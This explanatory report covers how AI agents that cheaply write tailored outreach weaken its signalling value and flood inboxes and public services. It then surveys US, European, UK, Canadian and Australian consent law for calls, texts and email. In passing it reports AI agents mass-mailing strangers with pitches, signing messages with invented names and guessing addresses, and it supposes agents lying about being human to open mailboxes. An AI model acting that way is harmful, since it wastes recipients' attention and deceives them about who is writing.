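A long letter about the recipient's own work used to be good evidence that the sender cared. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of such evidence in 1973. An action works as a signal if it takes effort or money and only some people find it worthwhile. If everyone found it worthwhile to write long letters, recipients couldn't use them to tell which senders cared, however much effort the letters took.

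The sender's rule shows how this worked for letters. Suppose two people each want to make a sale to a stranger, and the sale would be worth $25 to the seller. One has studied what the stranger needs and has a 50% chance of a sale; the other has a 1% chance. When a tailored letter costs $11 of work, the first expects to make $12.50 from it and writes. The second expects 25 cents and doesn't. The stranger can therefore assume that a tailored letter comes from someone like the first sender. When the letter costs four cents, both write, and their letters look much the same.

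Job applications are the best place to measure this, because researchers can see who applied, what they wrote and who got the work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short proposal. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on the application. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals automatically, and the data show which applicants used it.

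Before language models became common, employers on a freelancing site paid more to hire people who tailored their proposals to the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, in a sample where prices ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it reflected effort, and freelancers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals no longer predicted who would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

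Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before language models and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Nobody observed these changes in the actual market.

Employers in the simulation come out slightly ahead because they pay lower wages, while able freelancers lose because they can no longer stand out. For unsolicited email, this suggests that sincere senders suffer along with recipients. The simulation may also understate the burden on recipients, because its freelancers compete on price and don't write proposals, whereas in a real inbox the letters keep arriving after they stop being informative. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin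 says employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Spending two minutes on each would take two hours.

Other studies find the same weakening of the signal but less damage. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also used Freelancer data, found that cover letters became less informative once freelancers had AI help. It found no evidence that the overall number of matches or wages had changed, though it covered only six months. According to the paper, other credible signals and the site's limit on how many applications each freelancer can send may have protected employers. Galdin and Silbert are less confident about those other signals because they estimate that a freelancer's visible record, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Most email inboxes have neither protection, since a stranger's email comes with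 no ratings and no single company limits how many a person may receive.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants got no more interviews because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by a person, but that preference is useful only if they can tell which letters those are.

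These studies concern employers who asked for applications, so they may understate the problem for people who receive unsolicited messages. An employer has to fill the job and will read at least some of the letters, but a researcher or a newsletter writer can stop reading strangers' emails altogether. *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, an economist's article in Knowledge at Wharton, says that letters used to signal interest in the job as well as the applicant's quality. In a stranger's email, interest probably matters more. The recipient wants to know whether the sender picked them for a reason, but a language model can supply a convincing reason for contacting anybody.

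Recipients also apply a rule, though rarely with numbers. An email is worth reading if the chance that it is useful, multiplied by its value, exceeds the value of the time it takes to read. Suppose that one stranger's email in ten is worth $20 to the recipient, and that each takes a dollar's worth of time to read. The average email is then worth $2, so it makes sense to read them all. If agents send enough other emails that only one in fifty is useful, the average falls to 40 cents, and it makes sense to delete them all unread, even though as many useful ones arrive as before.

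The writer Robin Sloan, who has a project of his own to promote, complains that AI-written promotional emails raise the "noise floor", which makes it harder for sincere people to write to strangers at all. The ones he gets connect the sender's project to obscure parts of his work. He doesn't object to cold emails if they are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal, and readers can at least quickly dismiss an email that is openly a mass mailing.

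### Recipients who have to answer

Deleting everything unread is a poor solution, but it limits the burden on recipients. Some recipients, such as public offices, can't do this because they often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. Each message then takes them as much work as handling the request properly requires.

Schmitz and colleagues call the resulting problem agentic flooding. They use the term for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service and substantially strain it. They count even an ordinary chatbot that can search the web as an AI agent. The requests are not quite unsolicited outreach, since the office exists partly to receive them, but the mechanism is the same. People submit a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, and submitting now takes less effort while handling the request takes the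 office as much work as before.

The definition covers two kinds of flooding. In quantitative flooding, the office gets more requests, and in qualitative flooding, each request becomes longer or more complicated. The first raises the number of messages and the second raises the time each one takes, so when both happen the effects multiply. If a court received 55% more cases and each took 50% longer, its workload would more than double. Limiting how many requests one person may submit would help with quantitative flooding, but not with a single filing of several thousand pages.

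Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and largely attributed it to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were over 4,000 pages long. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests because of a wave of AI-written ones.

Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to search for more cases in twelve countries, and a person checked the results. The search produced 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries, and in 58 of them government officials themselves said AI was involved. The researchers classed 90% of the cases as qualitative flooding and 60% as quantitative,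 with half showing both.

In 87% of the cases, the cause was people using a language model to write sophisticated text with little effort, which they then generally submitted themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents that handle the whole process. This may partly be because officials can often recognize an AI-written letter but can't distinguish a short form filled in by an agent from any other.

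The evidence is good enough to justify taking the problem seriously, but not to establish its size. Officials can be wrong about why they are busy, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures over time. Schmitz and colleagues say they can't make causal claims or estimate how common flooding is. The strain they found was mostly moderate, and they think services are unlikely to collapse. They worry more about the response, because a fee is quick to introduce and effective but deters poor people the most.

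The services at greatest risk seem to be those where a successful request is worth a lot of money and the paperwork used to put people off. That difficulty had been limiting demand, though nobody had planned it as a safeguard. Volunteers who maintain free software that other people rely on are in a similar position. They have no legal duty to answer a stranger's bug report, but any report might describe a real security flaw, and ignoring that one could expose everyone who uses the program. So they have to read each report closely enough to judge it. A maintainer with five hours a week for a project would spend most of that time ruling out ten reports at 25 minutes each, and a well-written false report takes longer to rule out than a clumsy one. The volunteers who run Mastodon servers had a milder version of this problem when iLands agents wrote to them, because requests to an administrator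 may come from someone who really needs help.

### What recipients gain

Recipients can benefit too. Jay liked the emails he got from two agents, and dozens of researchers answered ColonistOne in detail, which busy people seldom do for messages they resent. If an email has a one in fifty chance of bringing its recipient something worth $100, it is worth $2 on average, while the two minutes spent reading it are worth $1 at $30 an hour. Counting only the reading time would make this email look like a $1 loss.

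But these gains are easy to overcount. If a flat owner's agent asks forty plumbers instead of three, the one who gets the job earns only what another plumber would have earned. At two minutes each, the forty plumbers spend 80 minutes in total, whereas three would have spent six. The flat owner may well get a lower price, but that saving comes out of the plumber's income. Similarly, the $4,200 that a developer's agent negotiated off the price of a car was money the dealer didn't receive.

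The case is stronger for people who could not previously write a good letter. Schmitz and colleagues describe how agents can help someone understand complicated rules, fill in forms and keep going through a stressful procedure. The effort of writing used to keep out frivolous requests, but it also kept out people with a good claim who write badly or don't know what they are entitled to. Some of the extra work in public offices must therefore come from people who should have been applying all along, and calling all of it a burden would be unfair to them. If governments respond by charging fees, these people may be the first to drop out again.

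Evidence from hiring gives this argument less support. In the field experiments, weaker applicants' letters improved the most, but the improvement didn't get them interviews. Galdin and Silbert's simulation moves work towards freelancers who had ranked low, but it can't show whether they deserved it. Their model infers ability from a freelancer's chosen effort and price, so it would probably underrate an excellent programmer who found writing painful. Such people could account for some of the 14% increase for the bottom fifth, but probably not most of it, because effort did predict, on average, who finished the job.

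Recipients might also keep more of the benefits if they had their own agents to sort the mail. In 21 of the 84 flooding cases, governments introduced AI tools in response, mostly for a single step such as summarising public comments. Spam filters kept the costs of spam down, but Kanich and colleagues describe how spammers responded by varying their wording and sending even more, and Rao and Reiley warn that anti-spam proposals often fail to account for how spammers adapt. A sorting agent will also mistakenly discard some messages its user wanted. Still, if it could judge an email for four cents, about what it cost to write one with the phishing tool, sorting forty emails would cost the recipient $1.60, while reading them would take 80 minutes.

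## Consent rules for calls and text messages

If the flat owner's agent phones forty plumbers instead of writing to them, the calls could lead to $20,000 in damages, depending mostly on what kind of phone each plumber answers. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main US law on automated calls, someone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, when the usual nuisance was a recorded sales pitch, and left the detailed rules to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone network.

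The Act restricts two technologies. One is an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The other is an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. A person who dials by hand and does the talking uses neither. The restrictions also vary with the line:

| Line | Artificial or prerecorded voice | Autodialer |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| Home landline | Only with consent, unless the FCC exempts that type of call | Allowed |
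| Emergency line, including a hospital's | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| Ordinary business landline | Allowed | Allowed, unless it ties up two or more of the firm's lines at once |

None of these consent rules apply to emergency calls. The Act, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, also covers callers abroad if the person they call is in the United States, so an operator can't avoid these rules by running the agent on a foreign server.

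On mobile phones, the ban applies whatever the call is about, even if the caller isn't advertising anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited its own earlier ruling in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026) that the ban applies "regardless of content". A question about a leaking tap, asked in a synthetic voice, therefore falls under the same ban as a recorded pitch for insurance. The rules for home landlines are looser. For example, tax-exempt nonprofits may use a recorded voice without consent if they call no more than three times in 30 days and stop when asked. The FCC similarly exempts calls that have no commercial purpose.

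### What counts as an artificial voice

The Act doesn't define an artificial voice. According to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, the FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices fall within the existing restrictions. The agency also proposed large fines over calls that allegedly used a cloned voice and a false caller ID to spread misinformation before the New Hampshire primary.

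The ruling carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. Steptoe's *Seventh Circuit Issues First in the Nation Appellate Court Decision* (2026) explains that under *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, district courts hearing private TCPA suits don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. They can still find the FCC's reasoning persuasive, but they must interpret the Act themselves. So a judge could decide that an AI agent's speech is not an artificial voice, despite the ruling.

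A company seems unlikely to escape the Telephone Consumer Protection Act by arguing that an AI agent's voice is not an "artificial voice." The Ninth Circuit has held that "voice" in the Act means audible sound, partly because a 1989 dictionary defined a voice as sound from the human larynx. Excluding software because it has no larynx would make the word "artificial" useless, since no voice could then be artificial. A better defense is that an agent can listen and answer. Congress wanted to spare people the annoyance of picking up the phone and hearing a machine rather than a live person, and a machine that holds a conversation is arguably less annoying than a recording. But the Act covers artificial voices as well as prerecorded ones, and it makes no exception for those that can respond.

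A company might avoid the ban on recorded voices by not starting the call with one. *Howard* concerned a text message with a video of Ivanka Trump that the Republican National Committee sent to an Arizona man before the 2020 election. He had to tap the video to play it. Two of the three judges held that the Act bans a recorded voice only when the caller uses it to begin the call, and that this message began silently. They added that a live caller may ask whether someone is willing to listen to a recording. The third judge, Johnnie Rawlinson, objected that the majority had in effect rewritten the statute, which bans making a call "using" such a voice, without reference to how the call begins.

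If the majority is right, a person could open each call, ask whether the recipient minds talking to an AI, and then hand the call to the AI. That would probably be lawful in the western states, but it needs a human on every call, which removes much of the saving. An agent could instead text first to ask whether it may call, but that text would itself be unsolicited, and the law on texts is weaker.

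In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new duties to disclose them. Callers would have to mention AI when they ask for consent and again on each call, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Proposes First AI-Generated Robocall & Robotext Rules*. Scott's *Federal Communications Commission Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts* describes a narrower duty for texts, covering only autodialed messages with AI-generated content. The FCC also wanted to protect useful applications, such as AI that helps people with disabilities use the phone. On a literal reading, someone who can't speak and calls a friend's mobile through a synthetic voice is using an artificial voice, though the friend would presumably have consented.

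The FCC's AI proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, and the agency has since been moving towards fewer rules. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency's three commissioners voted unanimously to propose simplifying or dropping several TCPA rules that they consider outdated or harmful. Even if the FCC adopted the AI proposal, it would do little to protect recipients' attention, because a disclosure can help them decide whether to hang up only after the call has interrupted them.

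### Consent and its withdrawal

The Act requires "prior express consent" but doesn't specify its form. Since 2012 the FCC has required written consent before a caller uses an artificial or prerecorded voice to advertise or sell something. Spoken consent is enough for other calls, which the FCC labels informational.

In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FCC had no basis in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act for requiring written consent to some recorded calls. Radley Bradford had given his mobile number to a pest-control company when he signed up for a service plan, and the company sent him recorded calls to arrange renewal inspections. He booked the inspections and renewed the plan four times, but later sued because he had never agreed to such calls in writing. The court relied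 on a 1990 law dictionary to find that the "express consent" required by the Act could be spoken or written.

Venable's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* notes that the decision expressly rejects the FCC's 2012 reading. But the decision binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and courts elsewhere can still side with the FCC. A company whose agent calls people across the country would be unwise to rely on spoken consent, especially since it might later have to prove that the person gave it.

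*Bradford* may matter more to AI agents for its treatment of consent. Under the dictionary definition, express consent is direct and unequivocal, "requiring no inference or implication". Bradford had only given his number so that the company could contact him, and apparently expected appointment reminders. The judges applied the strict definition generously, holding that he had also consented to the renewal calls because he had set no limit and never objected. An agent that finds a number online has a weaker claim to consent, because the person has no contract with its principal and did not give the number to that principal in particular.

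People can also withdraw consent, but the FCC has postponed part of its rule on withdrawal. Under that part, known as "revoke all", a pharmacy that uses an AI voice for both prescription reminders and delivery updates would have to stop both if a customer told it to stop the reminders. *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule* (2026) quotes a January 2026 order that moved the start date, originally April 2025, to January 31, 2027. Businesses wanted more time, and there is a reasonable worry that customers would lose messages they want. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Further Extends Effective Date for TCPA Revoke All Rule* (2026) explains that the FCC is now asking whether to change this part or replace it, perhaps with a rule that lets people choose which messages to stop.

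Even the full version would bind only the caller who received the refusal. If a plumber tells one customer's agent never to call again, that refusal does not cover the next customer's agent, and the Act provides no general way to refuse AI callers as a class.

### Text messages

Text messages usually contain no audio, so the voice ban rarely applies to them. The autodialer ban still can, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received login alerts from Facebook by text although he had no account there. He argued that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. The Court held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers, and Facebook was texting specific numbers linked to accounts.

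An AI agent that reads a number on a plumber's website and texts it is not using a number generator, just as Facebook was not. It could choose and text ten thousand people this way without becoming an autodialer. The definition of an autodialer dates from a time when machines dialed blindly and tied up the lines they reached. A sender who selects each recipient falls outside it, much as a sender who tailors each email starts to fall outside the usual definition of spam.

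The Ninth Circuit treats a text as a "call" under the Act, partly because texts are intrusive. It observed in *Howard* that an arriving text, unlike an email, usually lights up the screen, makes a sound or vibrates, and compared this with a ringing phone. But the plaintiff in that case still lost, and a text is lawful without consent if it uses no autodialer and no artificial or prerecorded voice.

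### The do-not-call rules

The do-not-call rules cover many of the texts that those two bans don't, as well as ordinary calls from human salespeople. People can opt out of sales calls in general by adding a home or mobile number to the National Do-Not-Call Registry. Sellers need permission to solicit registered numbers, except those of some existing customers. Each seller must also keep its own suppression list of people who have asked it to stop.

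Whether someone can sue over texts that break these rules now depends on where they live. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not 'Telephone Calls' Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) describes *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, decided in July. The plaintiffs said Blackstone had texted them advertisements for home sleep tests even after they replied "STOP" or joined the registry. The Act lets people sue if they receive more than one "telephone call" within 12 months in violation of the do-not-call rules. The judges reasoned that in 1991 a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sound, and texts don't reproduce sound. They also inferred that Congress meant something narrower by "call" because nearby provisions use a broader term, "telephone solicitation", which includes written messages.

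The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, acknowledged that the First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits had taken the opposite view of texts, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to resolve the split. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the Seventh Circuit has a fair point about the change of wording. State law still restricts some of these texts. Indiana and Wisconsin both ban sales texts to numbers on their own do-not-call lists, and the *Steidinger* plaintiffs had also sued under Florida's telemarketing law, according to Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*.

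The do-not-call rules have two larger gaps for AI agents. One is that they cover only solicitations, meaning calls or messages that encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in something. In *Hulce v Zipongo Inc*, a man on the registry sued over calls and texts offering him free nutritional services through his state-funded health plan, and the district court ruled against him. If an offer of something free isn't a solicitation, a request for help or data probably isn't one either. ColonistOne's questions to researchers would have been outside these rules even if it had sent them by text.

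The other gap is that a person can sue only after more than one call "by or on behalf of the same entity" within 12 months. If agents for forty different flat owners each call a plumber once, no entity has called twice, so the plumber can't sue under this rule. Congress evidently had in mind a company that keeps calling.

### Europe

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires companies to get a person's prior consent before using automated calling systems "without human intervention" for direct marketing. Member states can choose between opt-in and opt-out rules for sales calls made by live people. An AI agent that makes sales calls to consumers fits the automated category well, at least if nobody at the company takes part in the call.

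The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU, in its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations of 2003. Live sales callers must not call numbers on an opt-out register, and automated marketing calls require prior consent. The regulations define an automated calling system as one that can call a series of numbers from stored instructions and transmit sounds that are "not live speech", which describes a voice agent. But the ban concerns "recorded matter", and an agent that makes up each sentence as it goes isn't playing a recording in the ordinary sense. A seller could claim in court that the ban doesn't cover such an agent, though it would be strange for the law to restrict a fixed recording but allow a machine that can argue with the person who answers.

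Companies in France used to be allowed to make live sales calls to anyone who had not joined a refusal list called Bloctel. On 11 August 2026, a June 2025 law replaced this opt-out system with an opt-in one, as CMS's *Prospection commerciale et RGPD* describes. According to the Assemblée nationale, legislators first planned the change only for firms that adapt homes for disabled or elderly people, then extended it to telephone sales in general.

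The new rule covers landlines and mobiles. The consumer association UFC-Que Choisir's *Changement dans le démarchage téléphonique* (2026) explains that consent must be free, specific, informed, unambiguous and revocable. A company may phone an existing customer without consent, but only to offer a direct improvement to a current contract. An article on the French law site bjda.fr (2025) adds that people must give their consent to an identified business, which must keep a record as proof. Since July 2025, businesses can't make consent to later sales calls a condition of a purchase. An agent in France therefore can't rely on a ticked box that gives consent only to unspecified "partners".

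France's reform probably changes less for AI agents than for human callers, because automated marketing calls already needed consent. Its main effect on agents is that a company can no longer avoid the consent requirement by arguing that its AI calls count as live ones, or by having an employee sit in on them. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Sharma (2026), in *France bans unsolicited telemarketing calls under new consent rules, starting today*, reports Que Choisir's warning that aggressive sellers may turn to other methods, such as knocking on doors.

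### Insurance, a restaurant table and a used car

The consent rules are easiest to apply when an AI voice calls a mobile phone to sell insurance. In the US, the ban on artificial voices covers the call, so the company needs prior express consent. The FCC's rule requires that consent in writing, though a court in Texas would accept spoken consent. If the number is on the do-not-call registry and the company calls twice within a year without permission, the recipient may have a second claim. In the EU and the UK, the company needs consent because the call is automated marketing. In France, it would need consent even if a human made the call.

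The penalties are large enough to affect a sender's decision, which would otherwise ignore the burden on recipients. A thousand illegal calls could cost the sender between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Even if only one recipient in a hundred collected the $500 minimum, the expected cost would be $5 a call, or 125 times the four cents that a tailored email cost in the phishing experiment. The penalties deter senders only if recipients can find out who was behind the call, a problem discussed later under liability.

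The second agent calls a restaurant's landline to ask about a table for four. No federal consent rule applies, because the line is neither a mobile nor a home line. The do-not-call rules and European marketing rules don't apply either, because the caller isn't selling anything. This seems right for one call, since the restaurant publishes its number for people who want a table. But the restaurant has no more protection if a hundred agents call during dinner to compare tables and ninety-nine of them book elsewhere. When Congress passed the Act, it noted that businesses also complained about automated calls, but it left their ordinary landlines out of the voice ban.

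If the restaurant's number is the owner's mobile, asking the same question in the same synthetic voice requires consent. Many small businesses, especially plumbers, use a mobile as their business line, and an agent can't reliably tell from the digits because people can move a landline number to a mobile. To be safe, it would have to check the type of line before every call or treat every number as a mobile.

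In the third case, an agent phones fifty private sellers about a used car. Most of them will have listed a mobile, and the voice ban applies to mobiles whatever the call is about. Consent needn't be written, because this isn't telemarketing, and the do-not-call rules don't apply, because the caller wants to buy. So this case also depends on whether the sellers gave prior express consent when they put their numbers in the advertisements.

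Sellers who put their phone numbers in advertisements probably consented to artificial-voice calls about what they were selling, though no court decision cited here settles it. In 1992 the FCC said that telemarketers may call a number that someone "provided as one at which the called party wishes to be reached". Courts no longer have to follow that view, but *Bradford* supports the same conclusion. A seller who writes "call me about the car" has invited such calls more directly than Bradford invited renewal calls from his pest-control company. She could argue that she expected calls from people, and that the Act requires consent to a call in an artificial voice, which her advertisement never mentioned. But Bradford hadn't specifically agreed to recorded calls either, so the decision doesn't help her much.

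The buyer could still owe at least $25,000 for fifty calls if a court sided with the sellers, and up to $75,000 if the buyer had acted knowingly. A seller's invitation to call about the car no longer clearly counts as consent once the car is sold, or if the agent uses the number to offer the seller a loan. A loan offer would be telemarketing, so the FCC's rule on written consent and the do-not-call rules would also be relevant.

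The buyer can avoid nearly all of this by having the agent send texts. A text has no artificial voice, an agent that takes numbers from advertisements isn't an autodialer, and an offer to buy isn't a solicitation, so no federal consent rule would apply to the fifty messages or to follow-ups sent every half hour.

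## Consent rules for email and direct messages

If the car buyer's agent emails the fifty sellers instead of texting them, it doesn't need their consent under US federal law either. The main US law on email, the *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, mostly covers messages whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, and an offer to buy a car does neither. The act also lets anyone email advertisements to strangers without permission until they opt out, as long as each email meets certain conditions.

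In the Act's opening findings, Congress recognized that people spend time opening and discarding such mail, and risk losing messages they want among the ones they don't. It also estimated that unsolicited commercial email had grown from 7% of all email in 2001 to over half. But the Act gives recipients only the right to decline further commercial email "from the same source".

### What CAN-SPAM requires of a sender

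Despite its name, the Act can apply to a single message. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, tells businesses that it covers all commercial messages, including those to other businesses. A pitch that an agent writes for one programmer must therefore meet the same conditions as a million identical emails. This makes the Act easier to apply than Spamhaus's test for spam, because the programmer doesn't need to know how many other people the agent wrote to.

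Each commercial email must say clearly that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient agreed beforehand to receive it. It must give the sender's postal address, which can be a post office box, and explain how to opt out. The opt-out has to keep working for at least 30 days, and the sender must honor a request within 10 business days. The sender can't charge a fee for opting out, ask for more than an email address, or require more than a reply or a visit to one web page.

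iLands added its unsubscribe link only after people complained. Many of its agents were selling services, so any earlier pitches without a postal address or a notice about opting out probably broke the Act.

The subject line must not mislead. The "From" line and routing data must be accurate and, according to the FTC, must identify the person or business that initiated the message. One iLands pitch carried the name "Leo Ashford", which identifies neither. Whether that breaks the Act may depend on whether the name makes it harder to trace or answer whoever is responsible. A reply presumably reached the agent, but it might not have revealed whose agent it was. An accurate address can also count as misleading if the sender obtained the mailbox under false pretenses, for instance if an agent claimed to be human to pass a provider's checks.

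The CAN-SPAM Act also applies to some direct messages. It defines an email address as a user name plus an internet domain, "whether or not displayed", and federal courts in California have applied it to messages within MySpace and Facebook. Mastodon addresses fit the definition more closely because they include the domain of the user's server.

As with calls, an email opt-out binds only one sender, the one whose product the email promotes. If each iLands user counted as a separate sender, each of the 81,000 active agents could lawfully send the same person one advertisement, and that person would have to opt out 81,000 times.

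### When a message is commercial

Agents often mix a sales pitch with remarks about the recipient's work, as in the iLands emails to Jeff Sebo. The FTC treats a mixed message as commercial if a reasonable reader would conclude from the subject line that it is an advertisement, or from the body that its main purpose is to sell something. The position of the commercial part and its share of the message both matter.

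Suppose an agent emails a professor five paragraphs about the professor's latest paper and offers a $20 research brief in the last line. Judged by the length and position of the offer, the email is mainly about research. A professor who has already received forty like it would see an advertisement with a long introduction, but someone reading their first might not. Tailoring the email therefore makes it slower to dismiss and also makes it easier to argue that the Act doesn't apply.

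The CAN-SPAM Act probably does not cover donation requests, because they do not promote a product or service. Sebo received both donation requests and offers of work, so the Act would have covered only some of the emails, although they all came from the same platform and took up his time in the same way.

Under the FTC's test, an email's content seems to matter more than the sender's motive. ColonistOne's job was to market its operator's website, but a letter asking an ecologist what to read is not an advertisement under that test, even if it is part of a marketing campaign.

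### Collected addresses and penalties

An agent that copies an address from a website and sends a compliant advertisement to it does not violate CAN-SPAM. Collecting the address with software matters only if the email already breaks another of the Act's rules and the website carried a notice that it would not pass on addresses for mailing. The violation is then aggravated, and a court can triple the damages in some suits. Using software to guess addresses from combinations of names, letters or numbers also aggravates an existing violation.

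The AI Village agents invented most of the addresses they wrote to, but they probably weren't guessing addresses in the Act's sense. They tried one plausible address per charity, far from the "numerous permutations" in the Act, and an email promoting a free benefits tool may not be commercial anyway. The rules on opening accounts could matter more to agents. Using scripts to register several accounts for sending unlawful commercial email is an aggravated violation, and the FTC warns of criminal penalties for using false information to register for multiple accounts or domain names. An agent that opened ten mailboxes under ten invented names could put its operator at legal risk.

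The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each unlawful email. That maximum normally rises every year with inflation, but agencies are keeping the 2025 amounts. Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), a White House budget memo, explains that a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025.

State attorneys general can also sue for up to $250 per email, usually up to a total of $2 million. Internet access providers can claim up to $25 per email, or $100 if the header is false, usually up to a total of $1 million. Courts can triple these amounts for deliberate or aggravated violations. For some breaches, including a missing opt-out, states and providers must show a pattern of violations.

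Recipients can't sue under CAN-SPAM. The law on calls lets someone claim $500 for a single illegal call, but a person who gets an illegal email can only report it and hope that an official or a provider acts. The FTC can seek compensation for consumers, which it notes could include "the value of their lost time". This would directly compensate recipients for the attention illegal email takes, but only if the agency decided to bring a case.

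If an agent sent 2,150 unlawful pitches, the number of emails ColonistOne sent in one summer, the FTC could in theory seek $114 million in penalties. Even a one-in-a-million chance of paying the full penalty for an email adds about five cents to its expected cost, more than the four cents it cost to write and send one in the phishing experiment. But the maximum is a poor guide to what a small operator would pay, and officials may never hear about tailored emails that draw few complaints.

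### Countries that require permission first

Under Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a sender needs consent before emailing advertisements to individuals, whether the sender uses an AI agent or a human salesperson. An exception allows a company that obtained a customer's address during a sale to advertise its own similar products, provided the customer could easily refuse at the time and can do so in every later message. The directive lets member states decide how far to protect companies that receive advertising. Germany, for example, requires consent for them too.

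The UK's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) implement the same directive but largely exempt mail to companies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces PECR, explains in *How do we comply with the PECR electronic mail marketing rules?* that a sender needs consent, or must qualify for an exception, to email marketing to individuals, including sole traders and ordinary partnerships. The sender needs neither to email limited companies and other corporate bodies. Publishing an address doesn't count as consent, and consent given to one organisation doesn't extend to another. The ICO's *Key concepts for direct marketing using electronic mail* explains that the rules also cover private messages on social media.

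A seller must therefore get permission to email a plumber who is a sole trader, but not one who has set up a limited company. An agent often can't tell from a plumber's website which rule applies. The ICO advises senders who are unsure to treat the address as an individual's, but an agent trying to find customers has a strong incentive to treat it as a company's.

A sender writing to a company's address must identify itself and provide a way to opt out. PECR doesn't require the sender to honour an opt-out, but the ICO thinks senders should, since there is little point in offering one otherwise. Data protection law often requires honouring it if the address identifies a person.

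The UK's exception for customers could also put the flat owner with the leaking tap on many more mailing lists if their AI agent asks forty plumbers for quotes instead of three. The ICO treats asking for a quote as negotiating a sale, so any plumber who offered a chance to opt out when collecting the address might later be able to email the flat owner about similar services.

The maximum UK fine under PECR has been £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover since 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The law firm Freshfields says that the previous maximum was £500,000 and that company directors may now also face personal penalties of up to £17.5 million. Recent fines have been far smaller. RPC's *ICO issues fines over electronic marketing breaches* (2026) reports that two companies were fined a total of £225,000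 for nuisance messages, though these fines probably concern messages sent before the change.

Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL) also requires consent, but the sender can sometimes infer it. If people conspicuously publish a business address, a sender may assume consent to messages relevant to their work, unless they post a notice refusing unsolicited commercial messages. Australia's Spam Act 2003 has a similar rule for people whose work addresses are public. Either law can apply even if the sender sends only one message, and both require the sender to identify itself and provide a way to unsubscribe.

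The condition that a message be relevant to the recipient's work limits senders less than it used to. A bulk mailer with a million addresses didn't know what most recipients did for a living, but an agent can read a person's website and find a connection in seconds. One of the emails to Jay, the database developer, offered a report on his competitors. CASL, Canada's opt-in law, might have allowed that email because it would probably count as relevant to his work.

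The notice of refusal may be more useful against agents. It applies to every commercial sender that relies on the published address, including first-time senders, so one sentence on a website can have the same effect as thousands of separate opt-outs in the US. An agent can easily read and obey the notice, unless it found the address somewhere that left the notice out, such as a directory.

Australia also bans the use of address-harvesting software to send unlawful messages, but the definition covers only software specifically designed or marketed for collecting addresses, which excludes general-purpose agents. Australia's highest penalties, for companies that have broken the law before, exceed A$3 million for one day's violations. Canada's maximum penalty per violation is C$10 million for a company and C$1 million for an individual. Canada had also planned to let recipients sue, but the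 government suspended that provision in 2017 before it took effect.

### What data protection law adds

Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, may also apply to an agent that collects names and addresses from the web. These laws regulate the use of information about identifiable people, even when it concerns their work. According to the ICO, an email address that contains someone's name is personal data, but a general one that identifies nobody, such as a company's "info" address, is not.

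The operator first needs a lawful basis for using the data. If PECR requires consent for the email, consent is normally the lawful basis as well. Otherwise the operator usually relies on "legitimate interests", which involves a three-part test. The operator must identify a legitimate interest, show that using the data is necessary to achieve it, and weigh that interest against the person's interests and rights.

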